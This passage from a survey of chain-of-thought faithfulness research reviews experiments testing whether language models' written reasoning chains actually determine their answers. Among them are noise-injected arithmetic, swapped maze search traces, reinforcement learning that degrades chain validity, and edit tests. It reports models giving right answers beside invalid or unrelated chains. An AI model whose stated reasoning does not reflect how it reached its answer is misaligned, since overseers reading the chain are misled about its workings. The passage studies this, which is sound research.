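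NLProofS guards against such steps with a second model, the verifier, which sees one step at a time and scores whether its premises support its conclusion. The system averages this with the proof-writing model's own confidence to get a score for the step. A conclusion then gets the lowest score found anywhere in its support:

score(conclusion) = min(score(step), score(premise 1), …, score(premise n)),

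with every given fact scoring 1. The system searches for the proof that gives the target statement the highest score.

To answer a RuleTaker question, NLProofS searches for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation. A simple classifier uses their scores to choose "proved", "disproved" or "neither". The system then displays the proof that matches this answer, or no proof if the answer is "neither". On questions up to depth 3, it got 99.3% of answers and 99.2% of proofs right.

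The displayed proof always agrees with the answer because the system picks which proof to show after it has picked the answer. The proofs still affect the answer, since the classifier has no other input. When Yang and colleagues removed the verifier's score, answer accuracy dropped to 67.0% while proof accuracy stayed at 91.4%. They explain that a proof writer trained only on valid steps gives high scores to good proofs but has not learned to give low scores to bad ones. The displayed proof is therefore only half of the comparison that decided the answer, and its content affected the decision only through a single number.

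### Four proof orders on CLUTRR

In the systems above, the builders decided how answer and proof would be connected. Gontier and colleagues left that to training: their models write a proof and then an answer, and may use the proof or not. They varied the order and length of the proofs. For the puzzle about Florence and Betty, the formats were:

- **Short:** Gregorio is Betty's grandson, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter.
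- **Short reversed:** the same two steps in the opposite order, so that the first sentence contains the answer.
- **Long:** combine known facts systematically and write down each new one until the answer appears. This adds the step that Florence is Natasha's sister.
- **Long reversed:** the long proof backwards, again with the answer in the first sentence.

The researchers trained a fifth model with the word "none" in place of a proof. A puzzle's difficulty level is the number of facts in its story, and a level-k puzzle takes k − 1 proof steps. They trained all the models on 300,000 puzzles of levels 2, 4 and 6 and tested them on levels 2 to 10.

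Their first attempt was a warning about high scores. On the original data, the models got about 99% of answers right at the levels they had trained on and about 0% at all the others. The characters' names in each level's test set had mostly appeared only in that level's training set, so the models had seen many of the same facts. Gontier and colleagues replaced the names with 20 interchangeable tokens and started again. With stories in templated English, the main patterns were:

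| Level | Answers after the model's own proof | Validity of the model's own proof | Answers after the reference proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 (in training) | Good, except with short forward proofs | Better than at other levels | Better than the no-proof model |
| 3, 5 (between trained levels) | Good, except with short forward proofs | Poor | Better than the no-proof model |
| 7 to 10 (longer than any in training) | Poor in every format | Poor | Better than with own proofs, but falling as puzzles get longer |

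At levels 3 and 5, models often gave the right answer after an invalid proof. With the crowd workers' more natural stories, answers became steadily less accurate as the level rose, and most proofs were invalid.

The reversed formats generally led to better answers but fewer valid proofs than the forward formats. Gontier and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to get the first step of a proof right than the last. In a reversed proof, the first step contains the answer, so the model can copy it even if later steps are wrong. If so, the model uses only that one sentence of its proof. The steps meant to justify the sentence play no part in producing it, because they come later.

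On the templated stories, the model that wrote no proof tended to generalise better than all four that did. Larger networks did not reverse this. A model with 145 million parameters and short reversed proofs was no better than one with 2.5 million and no proofs. Gontier and colleagues infer that transformers have efficient internal strategies, which led them to suspect that proofs might be decoupled from answers.

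Yet the same result could instead mean that the models used their proofs. Gontier and colleagues also suggest that the proof-writing models did worse because their proofs were usually invalid and led to wrong answers, which would not happen if the models ignored the proofs. The last column of the table favours this explanation, since answers improved when the researchers supplied the correct proof. The proof text evidently influenced the answer. But a correct proof contains the answer, so a model could copy the relation without following any of the steps. Even copying failed on long puzzles, which Gontier and colleagues attribute to the answer appearing at positions not seen in training.

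### What the order of the text settles

When a model writes its answer before its proof, the proof text did not help produce that answer. The network may still have gone through the same steps internally before it wrote anything, in which case the proof would accurately describe those steps.

A model that writes its proof before its answer can use the proof, but the order doesn't show that it did. Models A, B and C from the arithmetic example all write their step before their answer. The iterative ProofWriter writes its conclusions before it answers the question, so it can use them in the answer. But it also writes each conclusion before the citation that supports it, so it can't use the written citation to reach that conclusion.

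### PrOntoQA's parsed chains

Saparov and He showed InstructGPT and the original GPT-3 eight worked examples, then had them write a chain followed by an answer. They ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each to test whether correct answers imply correct reasoning. Answer accuracy tracked the strictest measure of proof accuracy poorly and the more lenient measures better, especially those that let a model skip steps. They concluded that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability.

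That may be a fair way to compare how capable models are, but each data point is an average over a whole experiment. If longer problems make both chains and answers worse, the two averages will rise and fall together even if the model produces chains and answers independently. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular answer came from the chain above it.

The parsed chains are more informative about how models go wrong. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the steps from the largest InstructGPT model followed strictly from earlier ones and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the reference proof was usually a *misleading* step, one that is valid but leads away from the goal. If Fae is a carnivore and the question is whether she is herbivorous, concluding that she is a mammal is true but doesn't help answer it. The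 model sometimes returned to the correct path, though this became less likely the longer it had been off it. Saparov and He report that such detours often end in an incomplete proof and then a wrong answer. One would expect this if the answer depended on the chain, but also if the chain and the answer came from separate computations that both tended to fail on hard questions.

The model did much better when the problems used real categories and agreed with facts about the world, and its accuracy did not drop between three steps and five. Saparov and He suggest that it used its background knowledge to skip steps.

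### Right answers beside wrong proofs

A right answer with a wrong chain is evidence that the model did not compute the answer from the chain as stated, because an error in the chain would usually make the answer wrong too. Perfect agreement between chain and answer is not evidence for or against the model having used the chain, because models A, B and C all produce it.

How strongly a right answer with a wrong chain suggests that the model didn't use the chain depends on what was wrong with it. PRover's depth-5 proofs contained, on average, six of the seven correct arrows, and a system that relied on its proof might well still answer correctly with one arrow missing. Some wrong chains also lead to the right answer, as when a model makes Florence the daughter of Betty's son. And on true-or-false questions, a model whose chain has failed can still guess correctly half the time.

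The smaller all-at-once ProofWriter is a useful test of this reasoning because it writes its answer before its proof, so it can't use the written proof to reach the answer. At depth 5, it got 12.4% of proofs right. If it had answered correctly whenever its proof was right and guessed otherwise, it would have scored 12.4 + 87.6/2 = 56.2% on answers, but it scored 92.3%. This gap correctly suggests that the model didn't use its proofs. At depth 1, the same model scored 100% on answers and 99.4% on proofs, which gives almost no indication of this.

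Even a large mismatch applies only to the problems where it occurs. A model might follow its chain on short problems but answer directly from the question when the chain goes wrong. To test this, researchers would need to know what answer each wrong chain implies and how often the model gives that answer. Separate percentages for proof accuracy and answer accuracy do not provide that information.

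## Experiments that control what the chain teaches

Researchers who train a model can choose data in which the question and the chain sometimes lead to different answers, then check which one the model learned to follow. They can also pair every question with a chain from another question, so the chain contains no information about the answer.

### Putting errors into the arithmetic

Wang and colleagues took the first approach with their arithmetic task. For example, the question 2 × 9 − 19 leads to the step 18 − 19 and the answer 96, modulo 97. Their standard network has three layers and, judging by its dimensions, about 600,000 weights. They trained many of these networks, each on two million examples.

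They added two kinds of error to the examples. In a fraction ε₁ of examples, *question noise* replaces one of the two multiplied numbers with a random number. In a fraction ε₂, *chain noise* replaces the first number in the step with a random number. Neither changes the answer. With question noise, a training example might read 2 × 40 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96, so only the chain leads to the stated answer. With chain noise, it might read 2 × 9 − 19, then 50 − 19, then 96, so only the question does.

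Unlike clean data, these examples include mismatched pairs of questions and chains, so model A, which answers from the chain, and model B, which answers from the question, now have different training losses. If 1% of questions and 10% of chains contain errors, model A gets about 90% of answers right and model B about 99%, so training favours model B.

### Three measures of which route a network uses

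Two of the measures compare the network's outputs with the correct step and answer. Writing N for a count of test questions, the *reasoning inconsistency ratios* are

RIR₁ = N(step wrong and answer right) / N(step wrong),

RIR₂ = N(step wrong and answer right) / N(answer right).

Suppose a network writes a wrong step on 100 of 1,000 questions, answers 95 of those 100 correctly, and gets 985 answers right overall. Then RIR₁ is 95/100 = 0.95, which shows that wrong steps hardly harm this network's answers. RIR₂ is 95/985, or about 0.10, which is low mainly because wrong steps are rare.

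Both ratios depend on the network making mistakes. Wang and colleagues produced mistakes by sampling each token from the network's probabilities. A network trained with 10% chain noise then writes a wrong step about one time in ten. If the same network always wrote its most probable token, it should write the correct step nearly every time, and its answers would match its chains whether or not it used them.

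The third measure, the *interventional non-flip rate* (INR), does not need mistakes. The researchers replace the first number in the network's own step with a random one and check whether its most probable answer stays the same:

INR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[top answer after the original step = top answer after the altered step],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. Perfect skip-step reasoning, which ignores the step, gives a rate of 1. Perfect stepwise reasoning, which uses only the step, gives about 0.01, because one replacement in 97 happens to be the original number.

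A low non-flip rate shows that the answer usually changed, but not that it changed to the answer the altered step implies. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the network's probabilities for all 97 answers with those of a perfect stepwise reasoner, a perfect skip-step reasoner and a uniform guess.

### Clean chains and the critical noise level

With no errors in the training data, RIR₁ and the non-flip rate were close to zero, so the networks had learned to follow their chains.

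Wang and colleagues then trained networks with question noise of 1%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and chain noise from 0.1% to 90%. At each level of question noise, both measures stayed near zero until chain noise reached a threshold, then rose steeply. Below that threshold, the networks kept following the chain even when answering from the question would have given a slightly lower loss.

When the chains contain more errors than the questions do, a network that stops following its chain gets more answers right. Someone who chose between a network that follows its chain and one that ignores it by answer accuracy would then choose the unfaithful one.

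### How the route changes during training

With 1% question noise and 10% chain noise, a single network passed through several stages. It first learned the format, placing operators and arrows correctly within about 1,000 updates. It then answered from the chain, with about 90% accuracy. Next, it guessed almost evenly among all 97 numbers whenever the question and chain conflicted. Finally, it answered from the question, and its accuracy rose to about 99%.

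The training loss explains why this order is possible. A rule that is right with probability p, and spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other 96 numbers, has an average loss on the answer of

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/96].

This gives a loss of about 0.78 for following the chain (p = 0.9) and 0.10 for following the question (p = 0.99). In the mixed stage, the loss is almost zero when question and chain agree. In the roughly 10.9% of examples where they conflict, the network spreads its prediction evenly over 97 numbers, for a loss of ln 97, or about 4.57. The average loss is therefore 0.50. Each stage thus has a lower loss than the one before, although the mixed stage is no more accurate than following the chain. Wang and colleagues did find that accuracy stayed flat during the mixed stage, and that most sharp drops in the loss came when the network moved between stages.

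Other noise levels led to other endpoints. The accuracies below follow from the error rates.

| Question noise | Chain noise | Accuracy from the chain | Accuracy from the question | Route at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 90% | about 99% | Question |
| 10% | 1% | about 99% | about 90% | Chain |
| 10% | 10% | about 90% | about 90% | Mixed |

The network in the last row had not found the best available rule. When question and chain conflict at equal noise levels, each is right nearly half the time, so the network should divide most of its probability between the two answers they imply. Instead, it spread its probability over all 97 numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training had become stuck in a region where small changes to the weights bring little improvement.

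They also suggest that prolonged training on written chains may make models less faithful. Their results support this for data in which the chains have more errors than the questions, but don't show that longer training on clean chains would have the same effect, because a network that already follows clean chains would improve little by changing.

### Simplicity bias

Wang and colleagues attribute the networks' preference for clean chains to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to favour the simpler of two rules that are about equally accurate. Here, getting the answer from the chain takes one operation, while getting it from the question takes two.

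Their test with longer questions, of the form (a + b) × c − d, fits this explanation. With question noise at 1%, the networks tolerated more chain noise when the direct route took three operations instead of two. But the researchers also changed the modulus from 97 to 29 for this test, which may account for part of the difference.

A second test separates simplicity from position. In the normal layout, the simpler expression is also closest to the answer, so a network might rely on it because of its position. Wang and colleagues trained a network on clean examples with the simpler expression first: 18 − 19, then 2 × 9 − 19, then the answer, 96. Altering 18 − 19 still changed the answer nearly every time, so the network evidently still relied on the simpler expression.

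In this reversed layout, 18 − 19 is the question and 2 × 9 − 19 is the chain. A network that answers from the simpler expression therefore bypasses its chain, even though its training data contained no errors. RIR₁ and RIR₂ were 1.00 and 0.99 here, against zero for both in the normal layout. (The paper's text states this change backwards, but its table and explanation agree.) These ratios exaggerate the problem, because 96 pairs of numbers multiply to 18 modulo 97 and the network had little chance of guessing which pair the reference chain used. It may well have written valid chains that agreed with its answers, which would make it a real example of model B, produced only by the order of the text.

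So the same kind of network, trained on the same clean arithmetic, can use its chain or bypass it, depending on which expression is easier to work from. To tell whether a model uses its chain on CLUTRR or ProofWriter, we would need to know how hard the direct route is for that model, and the answer could differ between easy and hard problems in the same dataset.

### The shortcut experiment

Wang and colleagues also looked at questions that offer a shortcut. They used arithmetic modulo 38, and each example showed (a − b) × c, then d × c, then the answer, where d is the value of the expression in parentheses. Half the questions had a plus sign instead of the minus. If c is 0, the answer is 0 and can be found without working out d. They treated c = 0, c = 2 and c = 19 as shortcuts and compared those questions with the full test set.

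The paper reports that the non-flip rate was lower on shortcut questions and takes this to mean that the network relied more on skip-step reasoning, but by the paper's own definition a lower rate means less. The figure caption treats a large non-flip rate as the sign of unfaithfulness, and two other measures in the appendix point towards more skip-step reasoning on the shortcut questions, so "lower" is probably a slip for "higher".

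Even with that correction, the comparison doesn't show that shortcuts made the network less faithful. A perfect stepwise reasoner would also have a higher non-flip rate on these questions, because many alterations to d leave the correct value of d × c unchanged:

| Value of c | Share of random replacements for d that leave d × c unchanged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 2 | about 5% |
| Average over these three | about 52% |
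| Average over all values from 0 to 37 | about 8% |

For the same reason, a faithful network that wrote a wrong d would often still reach the right answer, which would raise its RIR₁. A fair test would use only alterations that change the answer the step implies.

### How far the arithmetic results reach

The sequence of stages also appeared with a modulus of 83 and with brackets around the multiplication. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the training on three datasets drawn with different random seeds, the timing of the stages varied, and sometimes the final route did too.

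Network size mattered too. With 1% question noise and 10% chain noise, a five-layer network followed the chain only briefly and had switched to the question by 10,000 updates. With a larger modulus of 113, the same network went through all the stages again. A network may therefore stop using an unreliable chain sooner when the task is easy for it. The results may not carry over to models thousands of times larger, which could do this arithmetic without any chain.

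Each chain in these experiments has only one step, and the errors are random numbers, unlike the systematic errors that people and models make. The networks also learned only by predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues leave to future work reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

### Mazes with the wrong search attached

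Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used much longer chains and did include reinforcement learning. Their networks read a description of a 30 × 30 maze, write a chain that records a search for the exit, and then write a path. The chains come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has still to explore and repeatedly takes the one with the lowest value of

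f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to cell n and h(n) estimates how many remain. Here the estimate is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The chain has one entry each time the algorithm lists a cell and each time it finishes with one, along with the two costs.

A program can replay these entries and check each one against the maze and the rules of A*. It can also reconstruct the path the search leads to, and this reconstruction serves as the deterministic map from chain to answer. A path counts as correct if it reaches the goal by legal moves, even if it isn't the shortest.

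The researchers trained three networks of about 380 million weights each from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They trained the first on only the mazes and their paths. The second network's training data also included the correct A* chain for each maze. For the third, they shuffled the chains among the mazes, so each maze had its correct path but a chain from a search of an unrelated maze. They later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 mazes with the chains written in English.

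The table gives the percentage of correct paths. The first two test columns use mazes without loops, but those in the second have long corridors. The third uses mazes with open, cave-like spaces, and the last uses mazes with randomly placed walls.

| Network and training mazes | Chains in training | Loop-free | Long corridors | Cave-like | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, loop-free | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
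| From scratch, loop-free | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, loop-free | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| From scratch, random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

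Networks trained from scratch on swapped chains did about as well as those trained on correct chains on loop-free mazes, and much better on mazes with random walls. Every chain that the networks trained on swapped chains wrote was invalid for the maze they were given. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-wall comparison with different starting weights and got a similar result. Shuffling the chains differently also made little difference.

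A network trained on swapped chains must work out its path from the maze, because the chain describes a different maze. On loop-free mazes, it solved 83.3% of problems, compared with 10.0% for the network trained without chains. The extra text might let the network do more computation before it answers, or learning to write searches might teach it how mazes work. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the chain acts like a useful addition to the prompt. In each case, training with chains can greatly improve a model's answers even if the chains are not faithful.

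The results differed for Qwen3-8B, which solved only 1.3% of loop-free mazes before fine-tuning. Valmeekam and colleagues note that training on swapped chains brought a large gain from that baseline. But training on paths alone brought a slightly larger one, so the swapped chains had no visible benefit. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may have seen mazes in its original training and needed only to learn the answer format. Correct chains did help on long corridors, where they raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%. Every correct path there followed a valid chain, so the content of the chain seems to have mattered in this case.

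#### Mixtures of correct and swapped chains

Swapping only some of the chains resembles adding chain noise to the arithmetic. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 loop-free mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped chains rose, then recovered as the share approached 100%. With half the chains swapped, 81.2% of the network's correct paths still followed a valid chain, compared with only 30.3% when three-quarters were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent chains matter more than correct ones. A network trained on both kinds has to predict which kind to write, and may not learn one consistent way of using them.

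#### Reinforcement learning on the mazes

The researchers then trained the networks further with GRPO, a method that generates a group of attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Accuracy improved whether or not the chains were valid. On loop-free mazes, the swapped-chain network's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, though it still wrote no valid chains.

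The network that had learned correct chains on random-wall mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid chain fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the corresponding network trained on loop-free mazes, the chains stayed about as valid as before. Training that rewards only the path can evidently let chains become less valid, though it doesn't always.

### Correct answers after incorrect facts

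In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar comparison on questions in ordinary English. The questions in one dataset, CoTemp QA, are about events that happened at the same time. For example, one question lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University. The chain first names the type of question, here "during", and then quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The answer is the museum.

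The researchers fine-tuned small language models on questions paired with correct answers and either no chain, a correct chain, or a chain that named the wrong question type and quoted the wrong facts. They did the same with MARCO, a set of real search-engine queries, and bAbI, a set of simple generated stories. In the table, each step column gives the percentage of correct question types followed by the percentage of correct facts.

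| Dataset and model | Answers, no chains | Answers, correct chains | Answers, incorrect chains | Steps, correct chains | Steps, incorrect chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1 / 79.0 | 20.4 / 56.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 / 79.4 | 18.8 / 73.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 60.0 / 81.2 | 21.6 / 75.5 |
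| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4 / 40.6 | 6.9 / 52.5 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9 / 21.4 | 20.0 / 43.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 60.6 / 24.7 | 17.8 / 0.0 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7 / 24.7 | 3.5 / 0.0 |

Training on incorrect chains led to better answers in three of these seven comparisons and worse answers in four. After such training, Llama-3.2-1B quoted the fact that Hasratyan worked for a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then answered the question about him correctly. The museum can't be inferred from that fact, so the model must have taken its answer from the question and its list of jobs.

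However, the step scores show a problem with this experiment. Models trained to quote wrong facts still scored between 43.9% and 75.5% for facts on CoTemp QA and MARCO, and on MARCO they scored higher than the models trained on correct facts. Either the wrong chains contained some of the right facts or the scoring gave credit for partial matches. The training clearly produced the intended kind of chain only on bAbI, where the score was zero. There, incorrect chains made almost no difference to Qwen's answer accuracy and lowered Llama's by about eight percentage points.

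#### What the 28% counts

Bhambri and colleagues report in their abstract that "correct traces led to correct solutions only for 28% test-set problems". As worded, this means that the model got both the chain and the answer right on 28% of all test problems, not that 28% of correct chains led to correct answers. Their results section doesn't show how they calculated the figure or which models and datasets it covers.

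The share of correct chains that lead to correct answers can be much higher than the share of all problems where both chain and answer are correct. If a model writes a correct chain for 30% of problems and gets both the chain and the answer right for 28%, then 93% of its correct chains lead to correct answers. The bAbI results are similar. After training on correct chains, a model got both the chain and the answer right on 22.6% of problems, and correct chains preceded wrong answers in at most 5.5% of cases. Even if that 5.5% is a share of all problems, at least 80% of correct chains led to correct answers.

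The more informative bAbI figure is 71.5%, the share of problems with a correct answer after an incorrect chain. Models with no chains got more than 96% right, so the problems evidently don't require a chain. Some of the incorrect chains may have missed only one of several facts, but it is hard to believe the model usually depended on them.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether chain accuracy and answer accuracy were related and found no statistically significant relationship. They conclude that the two are independent, but a non-significant result cannot establish independence. They ran the test only on models trained on incorrect chains, where a relationship was least likely.

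### From wrong chains to right ones

These studies show that a model can learn to answer well while writing chains that contribute nothing to the content of its answers. They don't show that models trained on valid chains ignore theirs too. Correct chains contain information that helps a network learn to produce the answer, which swapped chains lack, so networks trained on the two kinds of chain may have learned different rules.

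In the arithmetic experiments, a three-layer network trained with enough chain noise learned to answer from the question, so networks of that kind can do without a valid chain. The same architecture still followed its chains when trained on clean ones. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the first network that the second also ignored its chain.

The maze results are some evidence that the network trained on correct chains used them. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that some of its correct paths followed invalid chains, but on loop-free mazes only 2.3% did. Across all five test sets, the checker found an error in 57.4% of this network's outputs, and only about 3% of those outputs had a correct path. The swapped-chain network solved most loop-free mazes after chains that were entirely wrong. If the correct-chain network had learned to plan in the same way, it should have found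 correct paths after bad chains more often.

This evidence isn't conclusive either. Two of the five test sets were so unfamiliar that the network solved no mazes, and some of its chains were so long that they left no room for a path. Hard mazes might also cause errors in the chain and the path independently. In another test, the researchers trained a network on 50,000 mazes with chains of up to 3,500 tokens. On mazes whose searches took 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, 61.7% of its correct paths followed a valid chain, and on those that took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, 51.8% did. But the checker rejects a chain of several hundred entries for a single error, and such a chain could still contain the right path.

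In other experiments, the content of the training chains does make a difference. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on solutions to competition mathematics problems written by a larger model. The model got 23% of test problems right when trained on solutions that reached the right answer, 18% when a quarter of these were replaced with thoroughly flawed solutions, and 8% when all the solutions were flawed. But the flawed solutions also ended in wrong answers, so we can't tell from these results how much of the drop came from the reasoning. The model scored 19% when trained on solutions that just happened to end in a wrong answer, and Chandra and colleagues found that many of these contained mostly sound steps.

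Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that chains need not have meaning for a model to perform well. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) criticize people who read chains to learn how the model works, but not research into how the chain helps the model itself. Their warning is well supported, since a reader of the swapped-chain network's output would learn nothing about how it found its path. Finding out whether a network trained on correct chains works the same way requires tests on that network.

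## Editing the chain and watching the answer

An *edit test* changes the chain, keeps the question the same, and checks whether the answer changes as the deterministic map requires. With the puzzle about Florence and Betty, it would go like this:

1. The model reads the story, writes the chain *sister, brother, granddaughter*, and answers "granddaughter".
2. The experimenter changes the last relation in the chain to *daughter*.
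3. The experimenter gives the model the same story and query, with the edited chain where its own chain would be.
4. The model writes only the answer.

The map turns *sister, brother, daughter* into "daughter". A model that works from the chain should output that answer, while a model that works from the story should still output "granddaughter". If it outputs "niece", it has followed neither correctly. Without a deterministic map, it is often unclear what an edited chain implies, so the experimenter can record only whether the answer changed, and "daughter" and "niece" would count the same.

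A map also lets researchers design edits that should not change the answer, such as swapping a true item and a false item in a rubric that gives one point per item. If these edits change the answer too, the model may just be reacting to altered text. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) includes such placebo edits in its tests, where a program computes the right answer after every edit.

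### Early tests without a map

The best-known early edit tests had no map. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, including school science (ARC), algebra problems (AQuA) and logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA). They sampled 100 chains per question, with an average length of four sentences, and changed them in four ways:

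- **Early answering:** cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** have another model rewrite one sentence with an error in it, let the tested model continue the chain from there, and then ask for the answer.
- **Filler:** replace the whole chain with rows of dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** have a model that cannot see the question reword the start of the chain, then let the tested model continue.

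The tests target three ways a chain can be unfaithful. The first two check whether the model settled on its answer before the chain was complete. The filler test checks whether the chain helps only by giving the model more computation, and the paraphrasing test checks whether the chain's wording carries hidden information.

For the first two tests, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the chain came before the cut or the mistake. The table gives the area above each curve, which is 0 if changing the chain never altered the answer. Higher values mean the answer depended more on the chain.

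| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
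| ARC, harder questions | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC, easier questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The same model depended heavily on its chains for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, which shows that a chain can affect answers without improving them much.

One of the paper's examples shows that a changed answer can be hard to interpret. In an AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The added mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model continued correctly from there to 6%. But 6% was not among the choices, and the model picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. Because the answer changed, it counts as evidence that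 the model used its chain, even though none of the choices followed from the edited chain.

Letting the model continue its chain after an added mistake also makes the result harder to interpret. The model samples new text, so some answers would change even without the mistake. The model can also correct the mistake in the new text and answer from the correction, so the answer stays the same even though the model used its chain.

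Filler did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing left it about the same on almost all of them. So for this model, neither extra computation alone nor information hidden in the wording seems to explain why chains helped.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often a model gave the same answer with a full chain as with none. On seven of the eight tasks, the chain changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate test on adding between 2 and 16 numbers, answers changed less often with larger models and easier sums. The researchers suggest that people who need faithful chains might choose a less capable model.

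*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines whether this finding holds for other families of models. As its title suggests, accuracy can distort the measure. A model that gets 96% of questions right with a chain and 96% without can give different answers on at most 8% of them, whatever it does with the chain. A model may therefore look less faithful just because it is more accurate.

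### Four tasks where every edit has one right answer

In all of Somov and colleagues' tasks, the chain determines the answer, so they could check whether the model's answer changed to the one that follows from the edited chain. They tested twelve open models from four families (Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2), with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode and always took each model's most probable output.

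| Dataset | Question | Chain | Map | Edit | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | A rubric of true-or-false items | Add up the score | Flip items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | A factual claim, with evidence | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | Return "supported" or "refuted" | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | A statement about a table | A query that checks the statement | Run the query on the table | Change a column or an operator | 1,252 |
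| CRUXEval | A short Python function and an input | The value of each variable at each line | Work out the function's output | Change a value | 788 |

If the model's own chain is right, the researchers put an error into it (a *counterfactual* edit), and if it is wrong, they replace it with the reference chain (a *correction*). They then present the new chain as the start of the model's reply, followed by a label such as "Final grade:", so the model can add only the answer.

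In one RiceChem example, a student explains why removing a fifth electron from silicon takes so much more energy than removing a fourth. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. After the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6, as the map requires.

For another student's answer, the model marked four rubric items true but gave a grade of 6. When Somov and colleagues substituted the reference rubric, which had only two true items, the model gave a 2. They say the original rubric supported a 6, but their prompt defines the grade as the number of true items, which would be 4. So the model's grade matched the chain only after the edit.

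The two main scores record both stages. With f for the map, ĉᵢ and âᵢ for the model's own chain and answer on problem i, and cᵢ* and âᵢ* for the edited chain and the new answer,

F_ID = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[âᵢ = f(ĉᵢ)],

F_Strong = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[âᵢ = f(ĉᵢ) and âᵢ* = f(cᵢ*)].

F_ID is the agreement rate before editing. F_Strong requires agreement before and after editing, so it can't be higher than F_ID. The 7 that became a 6 counts towards both scores, while the 6 that became a 2 counts towards neither, even though the model followed the correction.

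The next table shows the published results averaged over all twelve models. The last column is F_Strong divided by F_ID, which gives the share of initial agreements that remained after the edit.

| Dataset | Agreement before edit | Agreement after edit | Both | Gap between before and both | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 points | 72% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 points | 65% |
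| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 points | 75% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 points | 49% |

Somov and colleagues found an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the four datasets, though some of the averages in their text seem to leave out the largest model. The small gap on TabFact is misleading because the models agreed with their own queries so rarely that agreement could not fall far. A quarter of that agreement disappeared after the edit, close to the share on RiceChem.

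These results show that the models did not ignore their chains altogether. On RiceChem, which has many possible grades, the average model gave the grade implied by the edited rubric 58% of the time. But the results also show that agreement before the edit overstates how reliably an answer follows the chain.

#### Larger models on rubrics and code

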